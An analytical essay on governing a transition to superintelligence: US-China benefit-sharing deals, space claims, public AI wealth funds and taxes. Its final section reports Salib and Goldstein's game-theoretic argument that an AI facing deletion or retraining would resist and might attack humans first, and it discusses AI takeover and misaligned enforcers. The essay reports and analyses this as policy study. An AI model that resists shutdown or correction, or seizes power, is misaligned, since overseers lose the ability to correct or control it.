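MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries racing to build superintelligence could promise now that whichever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything, but the winner will no longer have this reason to share once the race is over.

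Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) uses a simple model of this choice. Without a deal, one country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of nearly everything. The winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Each government gains the same satisfaction every time its resources multiply by ten, so a country with a chance *p* of winning values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 10 to the power of 4*p* units. At even odds that is 100 units, while an equal split would give it 5,000.

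| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left over to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

In the model, the United States would refuse an equal split once its chance of winning passed about 92%. Some deal is always possible, but it becomes very lopsided as that chance rises.

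Waiting reduces the average amount left to share, even though the race might become closer. Suppose America has a 90% chance of winning, and next year's news will move it to either 81% or 99%, with equal probability. The amount left to share would then be 8,256 units at 81% or 879 at 99%, an average of about 4,570, compared with 6,016 today.

These results assume that both governments agree about the odds, but rivals often disagree. If each gives itself a 95% chance, each demands 6,310 of the 10,000 units, so no split can satisfy both. The gains also depend on diminishing returns. A leader who valued twice as much power exactly twice as highly would gain nothing from a deal at even odds, and one who cared mainly about coming first would be worse off with a deal. Most citizens probably have neither preference, but leaders will do the negotiating.

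Each government would have to give up its chance of dominance, let the other inspect its data centres, and bind its own AI companies to the terms. In an ordinary future neither country gains a decisive advantage, so neither would have to share anything, but the inspections would still have exposed military and commercial secrets. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that prospects for talks have improved since the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May. But dividing future power and resources is a much larger subject than any the leaders are known to have raised.

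A similar agreement might be easier inside one country. MacAskill and Moorhouse think virtually all Americans would now agree that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could take control, those people will have more reason to resist restrictions and more power to block them.

### Holding the winner to its promise

A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful countries often break their promises. In 1994 Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, but twenty years later Russia seized Crimea. Sanctions and a bad reputation would deter a country even less if it no longer needed anyone else.

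Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in step, so that neither could win with a single breach and each could retaliate against small ones. The treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles worked roughly like this, with satellites and inspectors checking the numbers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty even limited defences, so that both sides stayed vulnerable. It lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. But missile silos are much easier to count than software improvements, and Forethought concedes that a country might build the decisive technology in secret.

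Its bolder suggestions rely on AI to enforce the agreement. Each country could install AI systems that would punish its own government for breaking the agreement, or the two could jointly build an AI-controlled force stronger than either. The countries have most to gain from a deal before they know who will win, but the systems that could enforce it may not exist until one of them is well ahead. They would also have to be sure the enforcer was aligned, since a misaligned one would already have the weapons it needed to take over. Forethought is unsure whether enforcement is possible but "more hopeful than not", which seems too optimistic.

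A more modest deal might cover only the next twenty years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, partly because nobody knew what Antarctica's resources were worth, and this may have made it possible to sign. But when the twenty years end, the stronger country will demand new terms that reflect its strength, so the weaker one will lose most of the protection it wanted. Both might also race to improve their positions in the last few years.

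### Claims in space

Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and asteroids hold large amounts of metals that are rare on Earth. A country with a brief lead in AI and robotics could take enough of this energy and metal to dominate other countries without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such a land grab to the expansion of Russia, whose territory grew fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons. They expect a settled star system to be much easier to defend than to attack, so the first claims outside the solar system might last indefinitely.

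*Continuing Legal Education Written Materials* summarises the present law on space resources. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body, and requires them to supervise their own companies. It leaves unclear whether a company may own what it mines, but a 2015 American law allows American companies to do so. The Moon Agreement of 1979 proposed an international system for using lunar resources, but the major spacefaring countries never ratified it.

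MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several possible rules, including a ban on owning space resources, a requirement for United Nations approval, and a requirement for broad international consent to missions beyond the solar system. The United States, China and the other countries that launch spacecraft would have to agree to give up the right to keep whatever their companies reached first. They would lose little by agreeing while nobody is mining asteroids. Once a company has billions of dollars' worth of equipment on one, it will lobby hard against any rule that takes its claim away.

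The two treaties suggest, however, that negotiating early isn't enough. In 1967 the Americans and Soviets were racing to the Moon and neither knew who would get there first, so both had reason to stop the winner from claiming it. In 1979 lunar mining was still decades away, but the countries most likely to do it could already guess who they were. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the theory that rivals agree when they are unsure who will win, however distant the gains are. If the theory is right, the best time for a treaty on asteroids may have passed, since one American company, SpaceX, now launches most of the mass that reaches orbit. Nobody has a comparable lead in travel to other stars, so a rule about those missions would be easier to agree on.

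80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that delaying risky activities in space might require more international agreement than is feasible, because companies want profits and governments want military advantages. It suggests deciding in advance how to allocate property and settle disputes. Companies would have less reason to fight such rules, because the rules would let them proceed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest a trigger clause, under which restrictions take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. The space trigger needs careful wording, because broad estimates, which include satellite television and navigation, already put the space economy at around half that level. The restrictions could therefore take effect before anyone had mined anything. They suggest dating the start of an intelligence explosion from when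 AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. But even insiders might not agree on when that had happened, judging by the conflicting polls of staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. The forum commenter worried that by the time anyone had verified the trigger, a dangerous system might already have escaped and it could be too late to act. This is a serious objection to using triggers against takeover, but a weaker one for space, where companies would still need years to build mines.

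### The case for waiting

Waiting has more option value than usual here because people may soon understand the world much better and have AI to help them think. An early agreement also risks lock-in, which means fixing rules or values in a way that later generations cannot correct. If diplomats had divided the world's future resources in 1925, they would have reserved large shares for the British and French empires. A split between the United States and China might later look just as odd, since nearly four-fifths of humanity lives in neither country. AI could make such an error permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves warn that AI systems might keep enforcing a treaty after both sides regret it.

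Private deals carry a similar risk. Forethought wants to let people trade claims on future wealth, so that a cautious person could give up part of a possible fortune in exchange for a guaranteed minimum. But in the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people, short of money and new to stock markets, sold theirs almost at once for very little. A small group of insiders became extremely rich. People who make that mistake just before AI replaces human labour could never earn the money back. Forethought proposes capping the amount anyone can stake at perhaps 10% of their future claims, and cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when made. The cap seems the more reliable safeguard, because it doesn't require a judge to distinguish a bad decision from bad luck.

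MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much of the preparation has little downside if the intelligence explosion never happens, and that it can't wait until the danger is obvious, just as nobody can buy home insurance once smoke is coming under the kitchen door. The first point is true of research, training for officials and better access to AI in government. It is much less true of a binding division of power, which could do great harm if its terms were wrong, so their reply supports such ambitious measures far less strongly.

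In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, the AI policy writer Leicht expects a gap, probably of years, between human-level AI and superintelligence, and worries that governments will be ready to adopt drastic measures during it. Office workers who have lost their jobs may demand a crackdown on AI, or social programmes the state can't afford. A country falling behind may attack before its rival pulls further ahead. Legislators who do not understand the technology will have to respond to many emergencies at once.

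Past emergencies give some support to this. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks and put expiry dates on many of its new surveillance powers. In 2006 it made most of those powers permanent.

Despite this, Leicht argues against writing the rules for superintelligence now, while people are calm. He thinks we know too little about the systems, the risks and the governments that will face them, so specific policies drafted today are bound to be unsuitable. He would rather protect governments' ability to decide well later, by limiting the damage to jobs, spreading access to AI among countries, and bringing more expertise into government.

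His objection is strongest against detailed technical rules. A promise to share power requires less foresight, since two countries can agree on shares without knowing how superintelligence will work, much as business partners can agree to split profits before they know what will sell. His advice also depends on the gap lasting long enough for governments to use it. He says most of his argument does not apply if AI takes off very quickly, and the forecasts of late 2026 make that more plausible. He largely agrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse on the measures that require little sacrifice.

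### Directions instead of detailed rules

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) offer a way to prepare without settling the terms of a treaty or constitution. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change the priorities of people who start with different politics. For example, someone who cares a little about economic equality and someone who cares a great deal may both have reason to care more, or to care about different kinds of inequality. The paper calls the pattern of these changes a "vector field", after the mathematical idea of attaching an arrow to every point on a map.

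There is a case for spreading power widely, because most people would rather have control of their own life for certain than a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. There is also a case for sharing the benefits with everyone, because superintelligence would expose everyone to danger. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear part of the risk, so anyone who cares about fairness should want her to get part of the gains. If extreme wealth meant that a tenth of a per cent of a rich country's income could give everyone on Earth an excellent life, making sure that the country gave something would matter more than whether it gave 1% or 10%.

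By these standards, a US–China split is better than a single winner but still leaves out most of the world. The two powers could fix this by giving up a small share of their resources. In Forethought's example, setting aside 1% for everyone else would leave each power with 4,950 units instead of 5,000.

The approach is less helpful when the directions it recommends conflict. Bostrom and colleagues want governments to be able to change even constitutions quickly, but also want enough continuity for people to rely on agreements made before the winners are known. A treaty that the parties can easily revise gives less insurance, but one that they cannot revise may lock in mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues don't say how much of one aim to give up for the other, and they leave concrete proposals to later work.

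Governments could also settle the procedure first and the terms later. A research note from Forethought proposes an international convention that would begin when AI passed certain capability thresholds. The United States would pause frontier development for a month while countries drafted treaties on the problems ahead. The delegates would know much more than we do now. But the likely winner might know it by then, and they would be negotiating amid the alarm Leicht describes. A month is also very little time to write a treaty from scratch. Countries could make the task easier by agreeing now on a few terms that require them to give up almost nothing, such as a minimum share for every country and a ban on private claims to other stars, and leaving the rest to the convention.

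## Whether to set up ways of sharing the gains in advance

A treaty could give every country a share of the wealth from superintelligence and still leave most people in those countries with nothing. Under concentrated abundance, income that most households now earn as wages would go to the owners of the machines. Governments might want to help, but they raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, and that revenue would fall too.

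Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, show that the most a government can collect by taxing wages, as a share of output, falls towards zero as capital (machines, buildings and software) takes more of the income. Whether this leaves workers and the government with less depends on how much output grows. Suppose an economy produces 100, workers get 60, and the government takes a quarter of that, or 15. If output doubles but workers' share falls to 10%, workers get 20 and the government 5. If output grows tenfold, the same 10% share gives workers 100 and the government 25, so both have more than before.

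The owners may not keep all the gains, either. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, thinks much depends on whether AI companies keep competing. If they do, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", and customers would benefit from lower prices. If a handful of companies win, most of the gains will go to their shareholders. Low prices are also less useful to people with no income. They still have to pay rent, and AI cannot lower rents in London by creating more land.

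### Labour's share of income today

American workers' share of income is already at a record low. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total of all wages, profits and other earnings. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 will probably be the first year in which that share is below half since records began in 1929. A Bureau of Labor Statistics measure, which isn't directly comparable, fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the newsletter Popular Information.

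AI probably explains little of this so far. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis, quoted in Jayakumar's *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay* (2026), found that in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, labour's share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the recent decline largely predate the AI boom. Other economists blame workers' weaker bargaining power, older kinds of automation, or changes in accounting (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026). For example, if the owner of a small firm starts to take her income as profit instead of salary, labour's measured share falls, but nobody is worse off. Barr has seen "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI. A falling share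 also doesn't necessarily mean lower pay, since profits may have grown faster than wages.

A trigger clause set at a labour share of 50% would already have taken effect on one of these measures but not on the other, and AI would not be clearly responsible in either case.

### Promises to give away extreme profits

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever became extremely large relative to world output. For example, a company might promise a fifth of any yearly profit above 1% of world output. That threshold is now about $1.2 trillion, far more profit than any company has ever made in a year. A company with profits of $3.2 trillion would owe $400 billion, and one with profits of $100 billion would owe nothing.

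The company's shareholders would pay, but only after it had succeeded more than any business in history. If superintelligence never comes, the promise costs nothing, so even an ambitious company might sign. If its directors estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance of owing $400 billion in some future year, the expected cost for that year is $400 million, and the company gets the goodwill now.

Making the company pay would be hard. With $400 billion a year at stake, it could fight the obligation in court or move its profitable work to a subsidiary that had promised nothing. OpenAI has already dropped a milder promise. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their money, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it reorganised and replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares for the nonprofit, about a quarter of the company. The nonprofit may have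 done well out of the exchange, but it now has a smaller claim on the extreme profits that the cap was meant to share.

### Public funds that own AI shares

If the public already holds shares, it does not have to wait for a company to keep a promise to share its gains later. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The fund is one of twenty proposals in the document, which the company describes as "intentionally early and exploratory". The others, listed in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, include moving taxes towards capital, turning productivity gains into shorter hours or better benefits, and treating access to AI as essential infrastructure.

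OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out together who would pay into the fund. Three months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares, according to a Financial Times report covered by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would give the public half of every company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI models, data centres, chips or advanced robots. Each company would issue new shares to the public for free. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more, halving every existing owner's stake. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his Senate office estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year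 would give everyone in America more than $1,000.

Sanders argues that AI is a public resource, like Alaska's oil, because it was built from the creative work of millions of people. Authors make much the same argument about training, but they want the money to go to them. Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a fund since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because Alaska owned the land the oil came from, while private investors paid for the data centres.

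It is also unclear where Sanders's $1,000 would come from. Munis (2026) points out in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* that several of the most valuable AI companies were making no profit, so they had nothing to pay out as dividends. The bill sets the yearly payment at 5% of the fund's market value but does not require the fund to sell shares to raise it. So in its early years the fund might be worth trillions but have very little cash.

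If superintelligence never comes, each version of the fund has a different cost. Under the Sanders bill, investors would lose half of some fairly ordinary technology companies. Many of these investors are not rich. Several state pension funds hold stakes in Anthropic, according to Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, and the new shares would dilute those too. A gift of 5% would cost owners a tenth as much. If the government bought shares at the market price, taxpayers would bear the risk of a crash.

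The Trump administration has already bought shares in other industries, making about thirty deals worth $27 billion in total since January 2025, including one with the chip maker Intel. But Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, notes that the income goes back to the government and isn't reserved for any particular use. Without a new law, profits from AI shares would not be set aside for people who lost their jobs to AI.

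### What a 2% stake would be worth

Suppose the American public, 340 million people, gets 2% of an AI company worth $1.75 trillion, and the company's value later rises a hundredfold. The stake, the company's starting value and its growth are invented.

| | Company's value | 2% stake | Stake per person | Yearly payment at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1.75 trillion | $35 billion | $103 | $5 |
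| After a hundredfold rise | $175 trillion | $3.5 trillion | about $10,300 | $515 |

The early claim costs the present owners only $35 billion. If the government waits until the company has grown, buying the same 2% will cost it $3.5 trillion, about two-thirds of all the taxes it collected in 2025. It could take the shares instead, but by then the owners would be far richer and much better able to resist. Countries also find it easier to reach an agreement before they know who will win.

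But the shares are no bargain at today's market price, so a government that buys them should expect roughly the same return as any other shareholder. Leaving aside interest and risk, a 1% chance of the company reaching $175 trillion would by itself be worth $1.75 trillion. Investors value the whole company at $1.75 trillion, so they must think the chance of a hundredfold rise is below 1%, or that the rise is a long way off.

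It may still be right to buy a public stake, for the same reason that people insure their houses. Korinek and Lockwood argue that public shareholdings pay most when AI transforms the economy, which is also when wages and the taxes on them would shrink. If competition makes AI cheap, the shares will pay less, but people will benefit from lower prices. A stake therefore pays most under concentrated abundance, where people without one would be worst off.

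Futurism, a technology news site, objects that OpenAI's fund would tie the public's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. This is a danger in an ordinary future, because a crash in AI shares might cause a recession and shrink the fund just as people lost their jobs. The fund would therefore be a poor replacement for unemployment insurance, though it could still be a useful addition.

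Nobody could live on $515 a year. A half share of the same company would pay each American about $12,900, which is much closer to an income, but obtaining it now would be expensive and unpopular with investors. A small stake also shrinks as the company issues new shares to staff and investors, unless the law entitles the public to some of those too.

### Taxes on spending and on capital

Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to need different taxes at different stages. In the first stage, when AI has replaced most human labour but people still do nearly all the consuming, governments would rely mainly on taxing what people spend. A steady tax on spending would reach rich shareholders because it works like a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on the wealth people already have. It takes the same share whether someone spends now or later, so it does not discourage saving or investing.

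A spending tax can also help the poor if the government divides the proceeds equally. If the rate is 20% and average spending is $60,000, everyone gets $12,000. Someone who spends $20,000 pays $4,000 and gains $8,000 overall, while someone who spends $1 million pays $200,000 and loses $188,000.

Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid taxing robots or computing power in this stage, even though such a tax seems more direct, because it makes companies build fewer useful machines. They would tax a household's robot cleaning service but not a factory's robots. OpenAI favours higher taxes on corporate income and large capital gains, and possibly on sustained returns from AI. Korinek and Lockwood would agree only in part, since they want to tax "rents", which are profits above what was needed to attract the investment. Rents are hard to identify, because the prospect of a huge profit at one company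 may be what persuaded investors to fund ten, nine of which failed.

In the second stage, AI systems control most of the resources and use them mainly to expand, so a tax on human spending misses most of the economy. Governments would have to tax AI's capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4%, though another plausible set of assumptions gives 11%. On capital of $175 trillion, a 4% tax would raise $7 trillion a year, or about $20,600 for every American, compared with $515 from the 2% stake.

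Compensating workers who lose their jobs to AI could be harder early in the transition than later. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which workers build AI, AI replaces some other workers, and one company controls it. At first, the company's profits grow more slowly than the displaced workers' losses, so a tax on those profits cannot fully compensate them. The government also has to tax people whose skills AI makes more valuable, such as machine-learning engineers. Later, profits grow enough for the tax on the company to provide full compensation. A law that relied only on taxing AI companies might therefore raise too little to compensate the first people to lose their jobs.

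Shifting taxes early from wages to spending would do fairly little harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Korinek and Lockwood note that the two kinds of tax have similar effects today, and that many countries already tax spending through a value-added tax. But retired people could fairly complain that they had already paid tax on their wages and would be taxed again when they spent their savings.

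### A basic income

Taxes and funds raise money, and a basic income is one way to distribute it. Musk has gone further and promised a "universal high income". He has not explained how it would work, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be*.

A basic income can start at any time, but it is the most expensive proposal if superintelligence never comes. Paying 340 million people $1,000 a month each costs about $4.1 trillion a year. That is an eighth of America's output and nearly four-fifths of what the federal government collected in taxes in 2025. Many people would pay more in extra tax than they received, so the net transfer would be smaller, but tax rates would still have to rise steeply.

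People might also work less, which is the main economic objection to a basic income. In a trial that Altman helped to fund, 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. In an ordinary future, that would be a modest but real loss. But the objection is strongest today, and would disappear in the future for which Musk recommends a basic income, because the economy would hardly need human labour.

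This makes a basic income a good candidate for a trigger clause. OpenAI suggests a similar arrangement, in which cash payments, training and wage insurance expand automatically once disruption from AI passes a set threshold. If the disruption never comes, the government pays only to keep the system ready. But if the threshold depended on total employment, an ordinary recession might trigger the expansion.

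### Weaker investment

The Center Square, an American news service, reports that critics predict the Sanders bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. Under the bill, a company that later issues shares to investors must issue matching shares to the fund, although Sanders calls his tax a one-time measure. If investors buy new shares to pay for a data centre that earns 12% a year, the fund gets half the profit without contributing anything, and the private shareholders earn 6%. They may well decide to build elsewhere or not to build at all.

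With a 5% public stake on the same terms, investors would earn 11.4%, so far fewer projects would be stopped. The fund could also pay its share of each new investment, but it would then need cash. Buying existing shares on the stock market would avoid discouraging new projects. So would a Windfall Clause with a high enough threshold, since few investors base their plans on a company earning 1% of world output.

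### Governments that own what they regulate

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it fines the company or delays a dangerous product. Abdullahi (2026) raises this conflict of interest in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. Some companies may welcome the conflict. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation.

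American states have been in this position with tobacco. Under a 1998 settlement, cigarette companies pay them every year, in amounts that depend on sales. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and dozens of states asked for a smaller bond because they feared losing those payments.

Sanders would give control of the fund to seven commissioners who own no AI shares and whom the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. The fund's representatives on company boards could put safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit. These provisions might keep the commissioners honest, but voters would still lose money if a safety rule made the companies less valuable. If the companies' value fell by a tenth, everyone's $1,000 payment would fall by about $100. A fund that held shares across the whole stock market would give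 voters less reason to oppose such a rule, because no single industry would determine the size of the payment.

The money from a public stake would be worthless in a catastrophe, but the votes could help prevent one. With half the votes, the public might be able to block a reckless release, which is one of Sanders's stated aims. A 5% stake would be too small to block a release, yet it would still give the government a reason to be lenient with the companies.

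### People in other countries

The Sanders bill states that AI draws on "humanity's collective intelligence" and that its wealth "must benefit humanity", but it pays only people in the United States. The girl in Azerbaijan whom Bostrom describes would share the risk and get nothing. If a tenth of the 2% stake went to the rest of the world, each American would give up only about $10 at first, or $1,030 after a hundredfold rise. Eight billion people would each get about 44 cents at first, or $44 after the rise. Larger payments would require a larger stake, or would have to favour the poorest.

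Foreign governments can also buy shares. Schena lists Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia among the countries that have begun to plan AI-focused funds. Poor countries cannot afford many shares. They could tax their own citizens' spending on AI services, even if the company and all its owners are in California, but this would raise little money because their citizens have little to spend. O'Keefe and colleagues meant the Windfall Clause to benefit all of humanity, so it has the widest reach of these proposals, but no poor country would have the power to enforce it.

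### Whether ordinary taxes can wait

The best argument against acting early is that governments can raise taxes once the money exists. They have done so quickly before, when the number of Americans paying income tax rose from about four million in 1939 to more than forty million in 1945. Korinek and Lockwood also think current tax systems are in some ways well suited to the change, because countries already know how to tax spending and corporate profits. A 4% tax on AI capital would raise far more than any stake companies are now offering to give away, and in an ordinary future nobody would have to pay it.

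This is convincing if elected governments keep their power. But wartime governments taxed workers who mostly supported the war and could not move their wages abroad. If abundance were concentrated, governments would be taxing a few very rich companies that could move their profits abroad and finance the campaigns of the government's opponents. Sanders complains that AI companies can already spend enough to threaten any candidate who wants to regulate them. Publicly owned shares would not be completely safe from such companies either, because a legislature can sell the shares or spend the income on something else. Alaska's governor cut the state's dividend by about half in 2016 to help balance the budget.

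Congress could instead pass the tax now, with a trigger. For example, it could raise the tax rate on any part of a company's profits above 1% of national output, or about $330 billion a year. Few companies would oppose this as fiercely as they would a tax they expected to pay soon. Once it was law, the winners would need majorities in both houses to repeal it, whereas they could stop a new tax with just enough senators to block a vote.

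## Whether to give AI systems property and contract rights

Schemes for sharing the gains from superintelligence assume that whatever AI systems earn will belong to people. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, instead proposes letting some AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue anyone who damages them, as companies can. They propose this to protect humans rather than for the AI systems' sake, because they think these rights would make a catastrophic conflict between humans and AI less likely.

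They have in mind an AI that can plan, has goals somewhat different from ours, and has very roughly human abilities. People could not reliably switch it off, but defeating them would involve some risk or loss for it. It need not be conscious, because the argument depends only on how it behaves.

### Why each side might attack first

The law treats an AI system as its developer's property, to copy, retrain or delete at will. If a system shares 40% of the developer's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the developer will want to replace it. The system has a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve its goals if it is deleted. It also has a reason to disable humans in general, because the police and the army would side with the developer. Threatening to punish the system would not deter it any further, since it already expects to be deleted.

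Salib and Goldstein give each side two moves. "Attacking" means trying to disable the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

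If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do the humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each by holding back.

The numbers are illustrative, but the result depends on their order. If a surprise attack destroyed so much that the winner got only 2,500, neither side would want to attack an opponent it trusted to stay peaceful. Salib and Goldstein accept that the real situation might be closer to this. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

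### Why a ban on deletion would not be enough

People who worry that AI systems may one day suffer have proposed protective rights, such as a right not to be deleted without good reason. In the model, such a right can produce an uneasy peace. Humans make the AI work for them but may not destroy it, so it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from war, and the humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get from leaving the AI alone.

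A small change in the numbers makes this arrangement impossible. Suppose a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, so humans have only 3,999 to divide with an obedient AI. They must give it more than 1,000 to keep it from fighting, but they also want more than 3,000 for themselves, and there isn't enough for both.

The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise. Protecting it would require humans to keep giving something up, and they would be most tempted to stop if they saw the AI growing stronger. An AI that expected them to stop would attack first.

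### How trade could keep the peace

Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Contract rights would let the AI claim the computing time, property rights would stop anyone from confiscating it, and the right to sue would stop people from getting better terms by threatening to damage the AI.

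In the model, a surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, but each side can attack only once. Each bargain is worth just 3 to each side, but they can trade repeatedly, and after 1,667 bargains each has gained 5,001. If both expect to keep trading for that long, the payoff from peace rises from 3,000 to more than 5,000, and neither gains by attacking a partner who trades.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just require more bargains. But adding bargains can't always make up for discounting. If each bargain is worth a fraction *r* less than the one before, all future bargains together are worth at most 3/*r*, however many there are. That exceeds 5,000 only if *r* is below 0.06%. With one bargain a day, trade would beat attack for a player that discounts the future by less than about 20% a year.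 With one a week, the limit is about 3%. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of bargains, which would easily be enough if each were worth as much as they assume.

The result also requires that nobody knows when trade will end. If both sides knew the date of the last bargain, each would want to attack just before it, and then even earlier to pre-empt the other. An AI that expected to need nothing from humans after 2035 might therefore attack before then.

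Even with unlimited trade, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by showing the AI that humans mean to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence, and in an experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners, and neither had to worry that the other would double its abilities within a year, as humans might with AI.

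### The rights they leave out

Salib and Goldstein would not let AI systems copy themselves freely, because they could soon outnumber humans. They also reject a right to self-improvement, which could upset the balance of power, and broad privacy rights, which would help an AI hide preparations for an attack. They take no firm position on votes or other political rights. An entity can have contract rights without the vote, as foreign companies do.

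These limits seem sensible, but they make the offer less attractive. More copies of itself and greater abilities would help an AI pursue almost any goal, so it might want to spend its earnings on the things the law forbids.

### Whether AI systems would want the bargain

A contract gives an AI a reason to behave only if the AI will still want the payment when it arrives. Salib and Goldstein grant that the models available when they wrote hardly pursued goals of their own. Companies have since built agents that work on long tasks, but these agents mostly pursue goals that users give them. A developer may also run a million copies of a model, each for a few minutes, and retire them all within a year. If one copy signs a contract, it is unclear which copy should be paid, or whether the next model would care about the payment. Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player and leave open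 how to count them.

The AI must also want something that humans can supply. At first it could buy computers and land from us, but we can sell each of those only once. After that, trade would depend on human work. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI might hire people even if it could do every job better itself, because of what economists call comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it more slowly.

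An AI might similarly pay people to maintain its servers and use all its chips for more valuable work. This makes sense if it is short of chips, because people do not need AI chips to live. If it is short of energy, keeping people alive uses energy it needs, and it would do better to seize the power stations. Salib and Goldstein reply that a very capable AI could overcome an energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors. But such an AI could also invent robots that maintain servers using less energy than a person does, and it would then have no reason to hire anyone.

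### If an AI becomes stronger than the state

A court can enforce a judgment only against a party the state can overpower. Salib and Goldstein accept that "we are dead either way" if an AI could easily defeat humans, because giving it rights would do nothing to restrain it.

Before that point, they argue, war would destroy enough that both sides could gain from a deal. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% from fighting and should prefer an equal split. As with the United States and China, the range of deals both sides would accept shrinks as one side pulls ahead. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, it would refuse any share below 98%.

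Salib and Goldstein would slow this shift by attaching duties to the rights. An AI could lose its property or its right to trade if it improved itself without supervision, bought weapons or paid for political influence. It would have to record how it used its computing power and let regulators inspect the records. They also suggest giving an AI more to lose by attacking, perhaps with a system that could cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. Such a shutdown might hurt an AI far more than it hurt people, but a false alarm could do enormous economic damage in an ordinary future.

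Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, doubts that penalties would work even before an AI became too strong to punish. Developers might not want to build in sanctions that cost them money, and an AI's motives may differ so much from a person's or a company's that fines would not deter it. If AI goes from human level to overwhelming superiority within a year or two, as in the forecasts of late 2026, there may also be little time for trade to build trust.

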